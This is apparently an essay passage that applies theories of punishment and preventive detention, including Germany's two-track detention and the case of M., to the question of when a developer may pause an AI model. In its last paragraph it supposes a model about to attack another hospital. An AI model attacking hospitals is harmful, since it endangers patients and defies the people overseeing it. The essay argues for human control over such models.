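Sometimes a measure is justified only when its two benefits are added together. Suppose pausing a model costs $2 million in lost use. The pause prevents $1.5 million of damage by keeping the model off and another $800,000 by making other models more careful, so the total benefit of $2.3 million justifies it. If the developer then tests warnings and finds that other models don't respond to them, the pause prevents only $1.5 million of damage, less than it costs, and the developer should look for a cheaper restriction.

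Retribution can't make up a shortfall in this way when a model has done no wrong. The model doesn't deserve even a small punishment, so desert adds nothing to the reason that a fairly small danger provides. If a model has done wrong and can deserve a burden, the two reasons can be combined more easily. In some theories of punishment, desert sets the maximum term and danger is used to choose a term below it. But a developer relying on such a theory would first have to defend the maximum, and would need a separate argument for keeping a dangerous model off after the maximum had passed.

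Separating the reasons can also keep punishments shorter. Germany argued that its two kinds of detention did this, because judges didn't have to lengthen a prison sentence beyond what an offender deserved in order to protect the public. The argument is reasonable, but the separation can exist in name only. M. served his punishment and was then held in much the same conditions. A developer that divides a ten-week pause into four weeks of retraining and six of punishment should be able to show what changes when the fifth week begins.

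A bad motive doesn't by itself make a measure unjustified. A surgeon who dislikes her patient may still be right to remove his appendix. Similarly, an executive who is furious with a model may be right to pause it if it is about to attack another hospital, though it would be wise to let someone less angry decide when the pause ends.
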